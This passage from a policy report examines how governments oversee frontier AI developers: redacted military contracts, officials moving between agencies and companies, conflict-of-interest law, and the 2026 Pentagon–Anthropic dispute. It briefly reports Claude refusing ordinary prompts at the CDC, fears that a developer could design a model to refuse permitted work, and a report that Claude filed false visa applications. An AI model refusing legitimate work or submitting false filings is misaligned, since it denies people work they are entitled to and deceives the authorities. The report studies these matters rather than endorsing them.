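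A developer with no staff inside the government may learn very little about how its models are used there. An American airstrike killed 120 schoolchildren on the first day of the war with Iran. When Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used his company's tools in the strike, he said he didn't know. A company can't report an incident it never hears about, so for models on classified networks, the customer may be the only one able to report a failure, and it may be responsible for that failure.

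### What lies behind the redactions

The government withheld parts of the contracts on grounds of military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. Some of these redactions are reasonable, since a list of the tasks an army gives to AI would help its enemies. But the redactions also cover new services that the department added as the projects grew, and all of a section called "System Oversight" in OpenAI's February amendment. That section might specify who can suspend the model or whether OpenAI must report faults to the department, but it might equally deal with passwords and user accounts.

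The released documents for Google and xAI contain no such section. Its absence is only weak evidence that their models have less oversight, because The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' contracts for classified networks.

Other parts of the military have disclosed even less. 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test Are Just Whole Pages* reported that the Air Force Research Laboratory answered a request about a generative AI project with many fully redacted pages.

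Jessica Tillipman, an expert on procurement law, argues that the rules for military AI increasingly come from contracts rather than laws. She calls this "regulation by contract" and doubts that it suits questions such as surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026). If she is right, such secrecy matters more than it would if the contracts dealt mainly with prices and delivery dates, because a redaction can hide a rule from the people that rule is meant to protect.

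Even a complete contract with a risk-forecasting clause would not show whether the developer ever delivered a frank forecast, or whether an official changed a plan after reading it. The best evidence on whether a customer acts on warnings would be in the forecasts themselves, test results, and emails between the companies and the department. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contract documents, so its lawsuit was unlikely to produce these records.

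## People who move between developers and government

Some of the officials who read developers' safety reports have worked for a developer or would like to. The movement of people between a public body and the companies it oversees or buys from is called the *revolving door*. Britain's rules on jobs after government service are meant to address three concerns, which the Civil Service Commission sets out when it advises on such jobs. Officials may do a company favors in the hope of being hired, they may take confidential information with them when they leave, and their new employer may gain improper influence over the government. People who move from a company into government may bring old loyalties or shares in the company with them.

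| Person | Government role | Developer role | Known restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director, US AI Safety Institute, 2024 to February 2025 | Anthropic, by December 2025 | General US law |
| Paul Nakasone | Director of the NSA until February 2024 | OpenAI board, from June 2024 | General US law |
| Matt Clifford | Prime minister's AI adviser until 2025; chair of the research agency ARIA | Anthropic, from September 2026 | Recusal, then resignation from ARIA |
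| Rishi Sunak | Prime minister until July 2024 | Adviser to Anthropic, from October 2025 | Limits on the role until July 2026 |
| Liam Booth-Smith | Sunak's chief of staff | Anthropic, from 2025 | No dealings with the UK government for two years after leaving it |
| George Osborne | Chancellor, 2010 to 2016 | OpenAI, from January 2026 | Two-year limits long expired |
| Collin Burns | Chosen to direct CAISI, April 2026 | Previously Anthropic and OpenAI | Replaced within days |
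| Kevin Weil | Army Reserve officer, from June 2025 | OpenAI's product chief when commissioned | Recusal from matters affecting his finances |

### From government to developers

Kelly held the job closest to the handling of safety reports, as the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. Under her, the institute reached the agreements that let it test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, according to Insurance Journal (2025). She left in February 2025, and by December she was Anthropic's Head of Beneficial Deployments. Kelly (2025) described the company's work with nonprofits in Fortune.

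That job has little to do with government testing. The institute also reached an agreement with OpenAI, which didn't hire her, so her move is weak evidence that Anthropic got easier terms. But the center's current staff can see from her move that one of the companies they test may later hire them.

Nakasone, a retired general, joined OpenAI's board four months after he stopped leading the NSA, and took a seat on the board's safety and security committee. He left the agency more than two years before Executive Order 14409 gave it a central role in reviewing models, so he can't have favored OpenAI in those reviews. He may still be valuable to the company because he knows how the NSA works and knows many of the people who run it.

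Matt Clifford wrote the British government's AI Opportunities Action Plan and advised the prime minister on AI until 2025. On September 2, 2026, Anthropic announced that he would lead its work with governments outside North America. The Stack reported that he would join a policy team of 70 people whose task included maintaining what the company called "productive relationships with governments in every region." He planned to keep chairing the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which spends public money on high-risk science.

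The government had already approved the job. The science minister, McDonald (2026), later told a parliamentary committee that officials learned of it on July 31 and agreed on safeguards with Clifford in August. Clifford would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic and would not use information he obtained at ARIA to help the company. Anthropic also pointed out that ARIA's executives, not its chair, decide on purchases and on spending within programs (Figueiredo, 2026, *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*).

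An MP nevertheless called the arrangement a "clear conflict of interest," and Clifford announced his resignation on September 7. He said he didn't want the new job to distract from ARIA's work. Stan (2026), in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, notes that The Guardian said pressure from senior MPs forced Clifford out, and that the same facts fit both accounts. The committee's chair said that "questions remain" (Times Higher Education, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, 2026).

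Clifford agreed to stay until November 6 while the government looked for a successor. The department set stricter terms for those two months, requiring ARIA to report every two weeks on how it was applying them and barring it from agreeing to any partnership with Anthropic. The partnership ban is unusual because it restricted the agency as well as Clifford. It removed the worry that his colleagues might favor his employer while he was recused, but ARIA could have lost a useful project because of its chair's other job.

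ARIA funds research and doesn't regulate AI, so the dispute was not about a safety report. For such reports, Clifford's connections elsewhere in government may matter more than his position at ARIA, because ministers deciding how hard to press Anthropic may now hear from someone who helped write their AI policy. McDonald left the committee's questions about AI safety for another minister to answer.

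Until October 2025, Britain's Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) advised former ministers and senior officials on jobs they wanted to take, and its published letters are unusually informative. In its *Advice Letter* (2025) on Rishi Sunak, the committee concluded that his job at Anthropic was not a reward for anything he had done in office. He had set up the AI Safety Institute as prime minister, but he had met Anthropic only once, at a roundtable with other companies, and the government signed its agreements with the company after he left. The committee was more concerned that he would appear to give Anthropic special access to the government during a debate about how to regulate AI.

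The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) limited Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, to advising Anthropic on strategy, economics and geopolitics. For two years after leaving office, he could not lobby the British government for Anthropic, contact it on the company's behalf or advise on a bid for its contracts. Sunak said he would give his pay to a charity he and his wife had founded. He also took an advisory job at Microsoft in the same month, according to ACOBA's list of his appointments.

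His former chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith, applied for a job that Anthropic had advertised. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on his case addresses the government's role as a customer. The Cabinet Office told the committee that the government's relationship with Anthropic might grow to include more contracts, and that Booth-Smith could use his contacts and his knowledge of government contracting to secure them. The committee barred him from any dealings with the British government on Anthropic's behalf for two years after he left government, and the company hired someone else to handle them.

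These limits ran from the day each man left government, in the summer of 2024, so for Sunak they covered only about the first nine months of the job. But the ban on using confidential information has no end date, and Parliament's rules bar both men from paid lobbying while they are members.

Such limits no longer applied to George Osborne, who had been out of government for nine years when OpenAI hired him. Reuters reported that he would run OpenAI for Countries, which helps governments with their AI strategies and extends overseas the company's plan to build $500 billion of American data centers. His confidential information must be out of date, but he still knows how ministers make decisions, and his job is to deal with them. OpenAI's chief operating officer said that governments needed help seeing how AI fits into public services such as health care and education, according to Bloomberg's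 *OpenAI Hires Ex-UK Treasury Chief Osborne for Global AI Push* (2025).

In June 2026 OpenAI also hired Dean Ball, who had advised the White House on emerging technology (Page, 2026, *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI*). In 2025 Ball had proposed that competing private bodies should oversee developers. The proposal predates the job and should be judged on its merits, but AI companies sometimes want to hire the people who design rules for their industry.

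Some former officials only advise developers part-time. The first members of Anthropic's council on national security and the public sector included David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Roy Blunt, a former senator who sat on the intelligence committee.

### From developers to government

In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI. Within days it replaced him with Chris Fall, a scientist who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, officials reportedly pushed Burns out after four days on the job. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that the department changed its mind while Burns was still going through the hiring process. An official thanked him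 and said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction.

Reports at the time suggested that he left because of his past at Anthropic, with which the administration was then in a bitter dispute, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. If officials removed him for that reason, they might have feared he would be too kind to his former employer. But they might equally have wanted to punish the company, or to avoid having a director who would defend it. An agency would normally handle an ordinary conflict of interest by keeping the official out of decisions about the former employer, and the concern should have come up before the appointment.

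The Army was far more relaxed about current ties. On June 13, 2025, it made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit, Detachment 201, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025). They were Kevin Weil of OpenAI, the technology chiefs of Meta and Palantir, and Bob McGrew, an adviser to the AI company Thinking Machines Lab who had been OpenAI's chief research officer until late 2024. OpenAI also won its first Pentagon contract in June 2025. The contract came from the CDAO, not the Army, and there is no sign that Weil was involved.

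The Democracy Defenders Fund, a political action committee, asked the Defense Department's inspector general on July 1 to investigate the appointments. In its letter, the group stressed that the men had kept their jobs in industry, according to MeriTalk. The Army commissioned three more executives in June 2026, including the technology chief of Cloudflare, an internet security company, bringing the total to seven, according to The Next Web. By then Weil had left OpenAI, and the Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* described him as the company's former chief product officer.

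An Army spokesman said the officers must stay out of any matter that affects their financial interests. They must also disclose their finances confidentially and take ethics training every year, and lawyers review each task before an officer starts it, according to DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026). These safeguards are reasonable, but because the disclosures are confidential, outsiders can't compare an officer's shares with the tasks that officer worked on.

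On paper Weil had the more serious conflict, because he was still an OpenAI executive when he became an officer, while Burns had left the industry before he joined the government. But the director of a testing center has much more influence over the government's response to a dangerous model than a part-time adviser. The different treatment suggests that an administration's relations with a particular company may matter more than any consistent rule.

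### What the law prohibits

Two sections of the US criminal code cover most of these situations. One of them, Section 207 of Title 18, restricts what people do after they leave the government. They may never represent another party before the government on a specific matter, such as a particular contract, that they worked on personally and substantially as officials. The ban lasts two years for matters that were only under their responsibility in their last year. Senior officials also may not try to influence their old department on someone else's behalf for one year after leaving, or two years for the most senior.

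The section doesn't stop anyone from taking a job. Kelly was free to join Anthropic, though the law may bar her for life from representing it to the government on the testing agreement she oversaw. The section also doesn't generally prohibit behind-the-scenes advice. A former official who isn't allowed to call her old colleagues can still tell the developer's staff which officials will read a capability report, what tends to alarm them and how to word the report.

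Section 208 makes it a crime for current officials to take part personally and substantially in a particular matter in which they have a financial interest. It also counts the interests of their spouse and minor children, of an organization that employs them, and of a company with which they are negotiating for a job. "Particular matter" includes decisions about one company and policies aimed at a small, identifiable group of companies, so it could well include a decision about which frontier models need review.

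Officials who own shares in a developer can comply with conflict-of-interest rules by selling them, staying out of the matter (*recusal*), or asking for a waiver if the interest is too small to affect their judgment. Some small holdings are exempt. Selling removes the conflict most completely but may be difficult while the developer is privately held.

Having worked for a company is not in itself a financial interest, so section 208 would not have kept Burns from evaluating Anthropic's models if he had owned no Anthropic shares. Under a separate ethics regulation, officials should stay out of matters involving a former employer for a year after leaving if a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality, unless the agency decides it needs them to take part.

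Recusal works well when a conflict affects a small part of someone's job. An official who oversees hundreds of companies can leave one of them to a deputy. But a director of CAISI who stayed out of everything involving Anthropic would miss a large share of the center's most important work, since only a few companies build frontier models. Judging a rival's model can also pose a conflict, because Anthropic may gain if the government delays a model from OpenAI.

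British rules cover more of what people do after leaving government, as Sunak's limits on giving advice show, but they are harder to enforce. In June 2026 the Civil Service Commission (2026) wrote to a former official about two breaches unrelated to AI. The person had started one consultancy job in September 2023 without asking for advice, and worked five days on another before receiving final advice. The letter came more than two and a half years after the first breach, and a developer could release several generations of models in that time.

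ACOBA closed on October 12, 2025, and the Civil Service Commission now advises on the jobs of former special advisers, the political appointees who work for ministers. Since Clifford's resignation, McDonald has asked his officials to look for ways their department can handle conflicts better.

The letters about Clifford, Sunak and Booth-Smith set detailed terms but don't mention shares in Anthropic. This gap is significant because someone paid partly in a developer's shares can still profit when the government treats the developer leniently, even if they don't lobby for it.

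All these rules deal with the interests of individuals. An official who owned a large block of a developer's shares would commit a crime by deciding what to do about its safety report. But an official with no personal stake may make that decision even when the whole department depends on the developer's model, because that interest belongs to the department. The only measure that restricted an institution, even partly, was the temporary ban on partnerships between ARIA and Anthropic, which was a response to one man's job.

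### Whether future jobs change officials' decisions

A list of people who moved between an industry and its overseers can make the two look too close, but it doesn't show that anyone made different decisions as a result. It leaves out most of the ordinary staff who changed jobs, because journalists notice well-known people, and it leaves out everyone who stayed or turned down an offer. It also can't show whether a company hired someone to reward past favors or because they were capable. To find out whether the prospect of a job affects decisions, researchers need to compare the decisions themselves. They have done this in other fields, with conflicting results.

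In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann studied American patent examiners, some of whom later work for firms that file applications. Examiners granted over a tenth more patents to the firms that later hired them than to others. Much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them, and it was strongest in years when firms were recruiting. Later patents cited the patents from these examiners less often, which suggests that the extra approvals went to weaker inventions.

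Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, seem to have behaved differently. Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia, Kevin Koh and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, traced the careers of 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. Their measures of a lawyer's toughness included whether the case named the chief executive and whether criminal proceedings followed. On the whole, lawyers who later left for private law firms had enforced the law more aggressively, but there were some signs of leniency among those based in Washington.

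The studies support two different hypotheses. In one, officials do favors for a possible employer. In the other, they want to display their skill, and the best way to do so is to be good at the job they have. The earlier threshold example, in which a neutral official acts when the expected loss *pL* exceeds the cost of delay *d*, can include both. Let *k* be the value to the official of whatever leniency does for her job prospects. She then restricts the model when

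*pL* > *d* + *k*

With the same numbers as before, the neutral threshold is 1 percent. If leniency helps her prospects and *k* is 50, she waits until the risk reaches 1.5 percent. If toughness impresses employers and *k* is −50, she acts at 0.5 percent. The prospect of the same job can therefore make her more lenient or stricter than a neutral official, depending on what the employer values.

The employers in the two studies had different incentives. A firm that files patent applications benefits directly when an examiner approves them. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC has less reason to want a lenient agency, because fear of the SEC brings it clients. Frontier developers are more like the patent firms, because the company that might hire a government tester is also the one whose model she is judging. There are few such companies, so if she annoys two or three of them, she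 may lose much of the market for her skills.

Secrecy also makes favors easier. An SEC lawyer's cases go to court, where a weak effort can be embarrassing, but outsiders have little to criticize when an official decides not to pursue a confidential capability report. By August 2026 Congress was asking why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Publishing its tests would have let CAISI's staff build a reputation with universities and other employers besides the developers.

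The skill hypothesis is also plausible. A government tester who finds a flaw that a developer missed gives the company's safety and security teams a good reason to hire her, and the developer sees the result even if the public doesn't. This incentive should be strongest for technical testers, who show their skill by finding faults. It is probably weaker for officials who decide whether to delay a release, because a company can be impressed by a test and still dislike the official who acted on its results.

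So the same agency might have demanding testers and lenient decision-makers. Neither study can settle whether this happens in AI, because examiners and SEC lawyers handled many comparable cases under established laws. A similar study of CAISI would have to compare how its staff treated their future employers' models with how they treated other models. CAISI had announced about 40 evaluations by May 2026, so researchers would have few cases to compare.

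### The shortage of independent experts

Governments hire from developers partly because they have few alternatives. Testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities requires people who know how companies train such models, how safeguards fail, and how a model might hide what it can do. Many of them learned this at a developer. In 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* named Paul Christiano as the institute's head of AI safety. He had led research at OpenAI on making language models behave as people intend.

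A ban on hiring former developer employees could make agencies even more dependent on what developers tell them. A former employee may know which claims to doubt and which questions the company would prefer not to answer. People also leave a developer because they disagree with it, so a past job there isn't reliable evidence of loyalty.

Strict recusal can waste a recruit's expertise. An Army official told DefenseScoop that one of the executives in Detachment 201 could not work on any AI program as a reservist but had been very helpful with managing talent. This restriction is probably right for someone with a large stake in the industry, but it prevents the Army from using him on much of the technology he knows best.

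The argument that experts are scarce is more convincing for testers than for the people who decide what to do with the results. Only an expert can tell whether a model can break into a well-defended network, but deciding whether that danger justifies a delay also takes judgment about the public interest, which people outside the industry can supply. The argument is weaker still as a defense of part-time officials who keep their company jobs, since a former employee has much the same knowledge without the company salary.

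Pay and job security also affect the supply of experts. CAISI's annual budget is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, and the center has lost staff. Fall resigned three months after replacing Burns, and the administration didn't disclose why. The head of CAISI's parent institute has been the center's acting director since then. An expert thinking of leaving a developer for the center now has to consider that its last two chosen directors were gone within months, one of them reportedly because of where he used to work.

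## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic drop two limits on the use of its Claude models. When Anthropic refused, the department moved to end its business with the company and told its contractors to do the same. This is the best-documented case of a government using its position as a customer against a frontier developer, because the lawsuits that followed made private emails and internal memos public. The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts.

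### The limits in the 2025 contract

When the department awarded Anthropic its contract in July 2025, it accepted a usage policy that was already looser than the public one. The military could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and do some kinds of intelligence collection. It could not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human making the decision.

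Anthropic had no technical way to enforce this policy. It couldn't see what the military typed into Claude, and it couldn't change or shut down a model that the military had already installed. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but the monitor couldn't block anything and Anthropic had no access to the scores.

The government had few complaints at this stage. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The one problem the government's lawyers later stressed occurred in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this.

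### "Any lawful use"

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every supplier, ordering officials in a strategy memorandum to put an "any lawful use" clause into all contracts for AI services. Such a clause lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose, even if the developer's own policy forbids it. Officials had 180 days to comply, according to *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* by Brianna Rosen, who directs a program on cyber and technology policy at Oxford.

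The memorandum also required the department to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment," where a model doesn't behave as people intend. In the terms of the earlier threshold example, Hegseth had in effect told his staff to treat the cost of delay, *d*, as large before any particular warning arrived.

### The negotiation

Between December 4 and March 4, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails with Emil Michael, the undersecretary who led the talks for the department. Amodei argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law doesn't address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing. In an email on January 15, he wrote that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models' "capabilities,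 edge cases, and failure modes," and that he was not questioning the department's military expertise. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The department held that a supplier may not veto lawful military action. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it "has no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in developing autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. If that was true, the two sides disagreed less about what the military would do than about who should decide and whether existing law was strict enough.

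In her July letter to Hegseth, Senator Warren pointed out that the department regularly buys huge commercial datasets that include Americans' personal data, and that no law forbids it to use lethal autonomous weapons in war. Rosen notes that the requirement to test such weapons rigorously comes from an internal directive, not a statute. The department can rewrite its directives, so an "any lawful use" clause partly lets the customer set its own limits.

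The sides may have come close to a deal. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the commentator thezvi (2026), relies partly on private sources and reports that much of the remaining disagreement concerned the words "as appropriate." The department offered to keep the ability to override or disable an AI system "as appropriate." Anthropic's lawyers saw the phrase as a loophole, because the department could decide that an override was not appropriate. At the last minute, the department was reportedly willing to drop most uses of the phrase, but it insisted on analyzing large amounts of third-party and public data about Americans. If this account is right, surveillance was a bigger obstacle to a deal than weapons.

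Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable," but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it. On February 26 Amodei said publicly that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

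### The designation and OpenAI's agreement

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Defense Department. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

The formal *supply chain risk designation* followed on March 3. The designation is a finding that a supplier endangers national security systems, and it can bar the supplier from defense work. Hegseth invoked a statute that, according to Rosen, the government had previously used against vendors linked to foreign adversaries, such as China's Huawei. She adds that the department could have ended the contract or reopened the bidding instead.

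Michael justified the designation in a four-page memo, arguing that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behavior during a military operation. He also wrote that the risk had grown when the company insisted on its terms, and again when it behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press." On March 4, a day after the designation, he emailed Amodei about the draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

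OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on February 27, the day Trump and Hegseth cut Anthropic off. It accepted the clause on lawful purposes, but Rosen writes that it reportedly obtained limits on mass domestic surveillance and on directing fully autonomous weapons. The models would run only in the cloud.

The department accepted limits on the same two subjects from OpenAI, possibly because OpenAI's limits restated existing law while Anthropic's went beyond it. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater," though his company had just lost the business.

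OpenAI's contract terms also changed. The company said the changes were in its favor, according to thezvi, who expected there might be more. Warren later asked Hegseth whether the February 28 wording still applied in May, when the department announced agreements with eight companies. She also asked whether the department had offered any of the eight narrower terms than it offered Anthropic, and cited a news report that officials hoped the new deals would make Anthropic give in. A full answer would help show whether the department objected to Anthropic's terms or to the company itself.

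Like the procurement expert Jessica Tillipman, Rosen thinks contracts are a poor substitute for proper rules on military AI. The department and OpenAI negotiated their safeguards hastily, privately and without oversight from Congress. Rosen also notes that neither company's agreement protected foreigners from mass surveillance.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, so on March 9 the company sued in two courts. One court ruled for Anthropic and the other for the department.

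| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Lin | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, three judges |
| First ruling | March 26: suspended the measures | April 8: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic on most claims | September 25: for the department, 2–1 |
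| Central reason | The government retaliated against Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic could build restrictions into Claude that the department didn't want |

In March, Lin wrote that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude." Michael called her decision "a disgrace" and said it contained dozens of factual errors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

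By the time of Lin's August ruling, the government no longer argued that Anthropic had secret access to models the military had installed, and it had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Lin found that the government had relied mainly on a lack of "trust" in a company that criticized it. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* explains that she also found officials had misunderstood how the technology works, and that Anthropic could have "readily dispelled" the error if they had heard from the company first. MeriTalk reported that her ruling also covered orders by eight other agencies to stop using Claude, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

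The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to the war with Iran. In April its judges described the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk" to one company's finances. They were reluctant to manage how the department obtained vital technology during a conflict, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box," while Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

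In September Rao joined Judge Gregory Katsas in upholding the designation. Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security work that the contract allowed. He didn't doubt the company's "noble intentions," but the legal test depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The majority could therefore say it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling. The majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The judges also cited tasks Claude had refused, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems.

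Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a reason for blacklisting, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The September ruling lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own work and its contractors' work, but it doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. The department was already planning to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

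On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the two judges had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The administration opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed similar rulings three times since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). No decision had been reported by early December.

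Neither side had softened by November 20, when Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk because its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two the company had defended in February. Anthropic had gone public the day before at a value of almost $2 trillion, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

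### A customer that turned on its supplier

The dispute shows that a government does not always protect the companies it buys from. In February the department had few substitutes for Claude on classified networks, and it kept using the model in the war with Iran. This dependence, represented by *u* in the threshold example, should have made the department cautious about attacking its supplier.

The department's behavior did match one case in the example, in which a customer can restrict others' access while keeping its own. Hegseth told contractors to stop dealing with Anthropic immediately, but required the company to keep serving the department for up to six months.

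The dispute also showed that the government's leverage over Anthropic came mostly from its power to influence the company's other customers. Canceling the government's own contract, worth at most about 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue, would have been a weak threat by itself. But Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns about the designation.

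An ordinary customer, such as a bank, can cancel its subscription if it dislikes Claude's terms, but it can't forbid thousands of other companies to buy from Anthropic. Lin made a similar distinction, treating the measures as an exercise of the government's sovereign power rather than its contractual rights. The case is therefore stronger evidence about governments that can punish the companies they buy from than about buyers in general.

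The department used its buying power to press Anthropic to remove its restrictions, and wasn't enforcing any safety report. At the February meeting, Hegseth didn't say that Claude was unsafe or insecure. The closest thing to a safety report in the dispute was Amodei's January email, in which he explained why Claude shouldn't yet do certain jobs. The department still insisted on being able to use Claude for those jobs if the law allowed them.

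### Defending democratic control

The department's conduct can be read more favorably. Voters elect the president and Congress, but not Amodei. If a supplier can decide which lawful missions its product may support, a company with very different values could use the same power to block a mission that most Americans want. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) agreed with Lin that national security can't end judicial review. But he argued that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses."

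Michael also gave a practical reason, saying Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, a commander would have good reason to object. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations, and Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

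This reading explains well why the department refused Anthropic's terms and turned to other suppliers, but it does not explain well why Hegseth forbade contractors to do even unrelated business with the company, or why Michael's memo dwelt on what Anthropic told the press. Congress is also part of democratic control, and the department had not given Warren the contract terms she had requested before her July letter. Officials may well have both sincerely objected to a private veto and wanted to punish the company that asked for it.

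Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company," so political hostility may explain much of the severity of the department's treatment of it. Nobody can tell from this case whether the department would have treated OpenAI the same way for defending the same limits, or whether another administration would have responded the same way. The dispute was also about terms of use, so it doesn't show how the department would handle a report that a supplier's model had become dangerous.

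### What a developer might expect from candor

Other developers watched the dispute, and some of them report voluntarily to the same government. No developer is known to have withheld or softened a safety report because of the dispute, so their conclusions can only be inferred.

Suppose a developer expects a benefit *b* from making a voluntary report, such as goodwill or help in fixing the problem. Let *q* be the probability that the government retaliates, and *c* the cost to the developer if it does. Looking only at its own interests, the developer reports when

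*b* > *qc*

The numbers are hypothetical, but *c* could be as high as $2 billion if the government retaliated in the way Anthropic described to the court. With a *b* of $20 million, a 1 percent chance of retaliation would be enough to keep the developer silent. A legal duty to report helps only if the penalty for silence is large. A $1 million fine, the most that California can seek for one violation, would raise that threshold to just 1.05 percent.

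The chance of retaliation probably depends on what the report is about. Officials can welcome news that a model is powerful. A month after the designation, Anthropic briefed senior officials on Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities. White House officials were soon discussing "opportunities for collaboration" with Amodei, and the NSA and NASA began using the model, according to news reports that Lin cited.

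A developer may take more risk by describing how it restricts a model, or why the model isn't fit for the customer's intended use. The D.C. Circuit's majority relied on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. In November, a think tank aligned with Trump cited Anthropic's statements about the threats that frontier models pose to support the department in court (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). In neither case did the department punish a safety report, but a cautious lawyer could conclude that frank statements about a model's limits may be used as evidence against the company.

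Anthropic seems to have kept sharing information with the government. Besides the Mythos briefings, it told the authorities in the autumn that Claude had filed false visa applications. Its testing agreement with CAISI apparently continued during the dispute, even though other offices of the Commerce Department removed Anthropic's products in March. A company the government has called untrustworthy may have extra reason to be candid, since a concealed incident would seem to prove the accusation.

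Smaller developers, or ones with more government business, might be less willing to take the risk. In a brief to Lin's court, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures would "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand how AI could cause a catastrophe. This was a prediction about professional debate, not an account of a withheld report. Researchers with access to both sets of documents could look for such an effect by comparing what a developer tells the Pentagon about a model with what it must tell the European Commission.

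## What governments did after learning of incidents and dangerous capabilities in 2026

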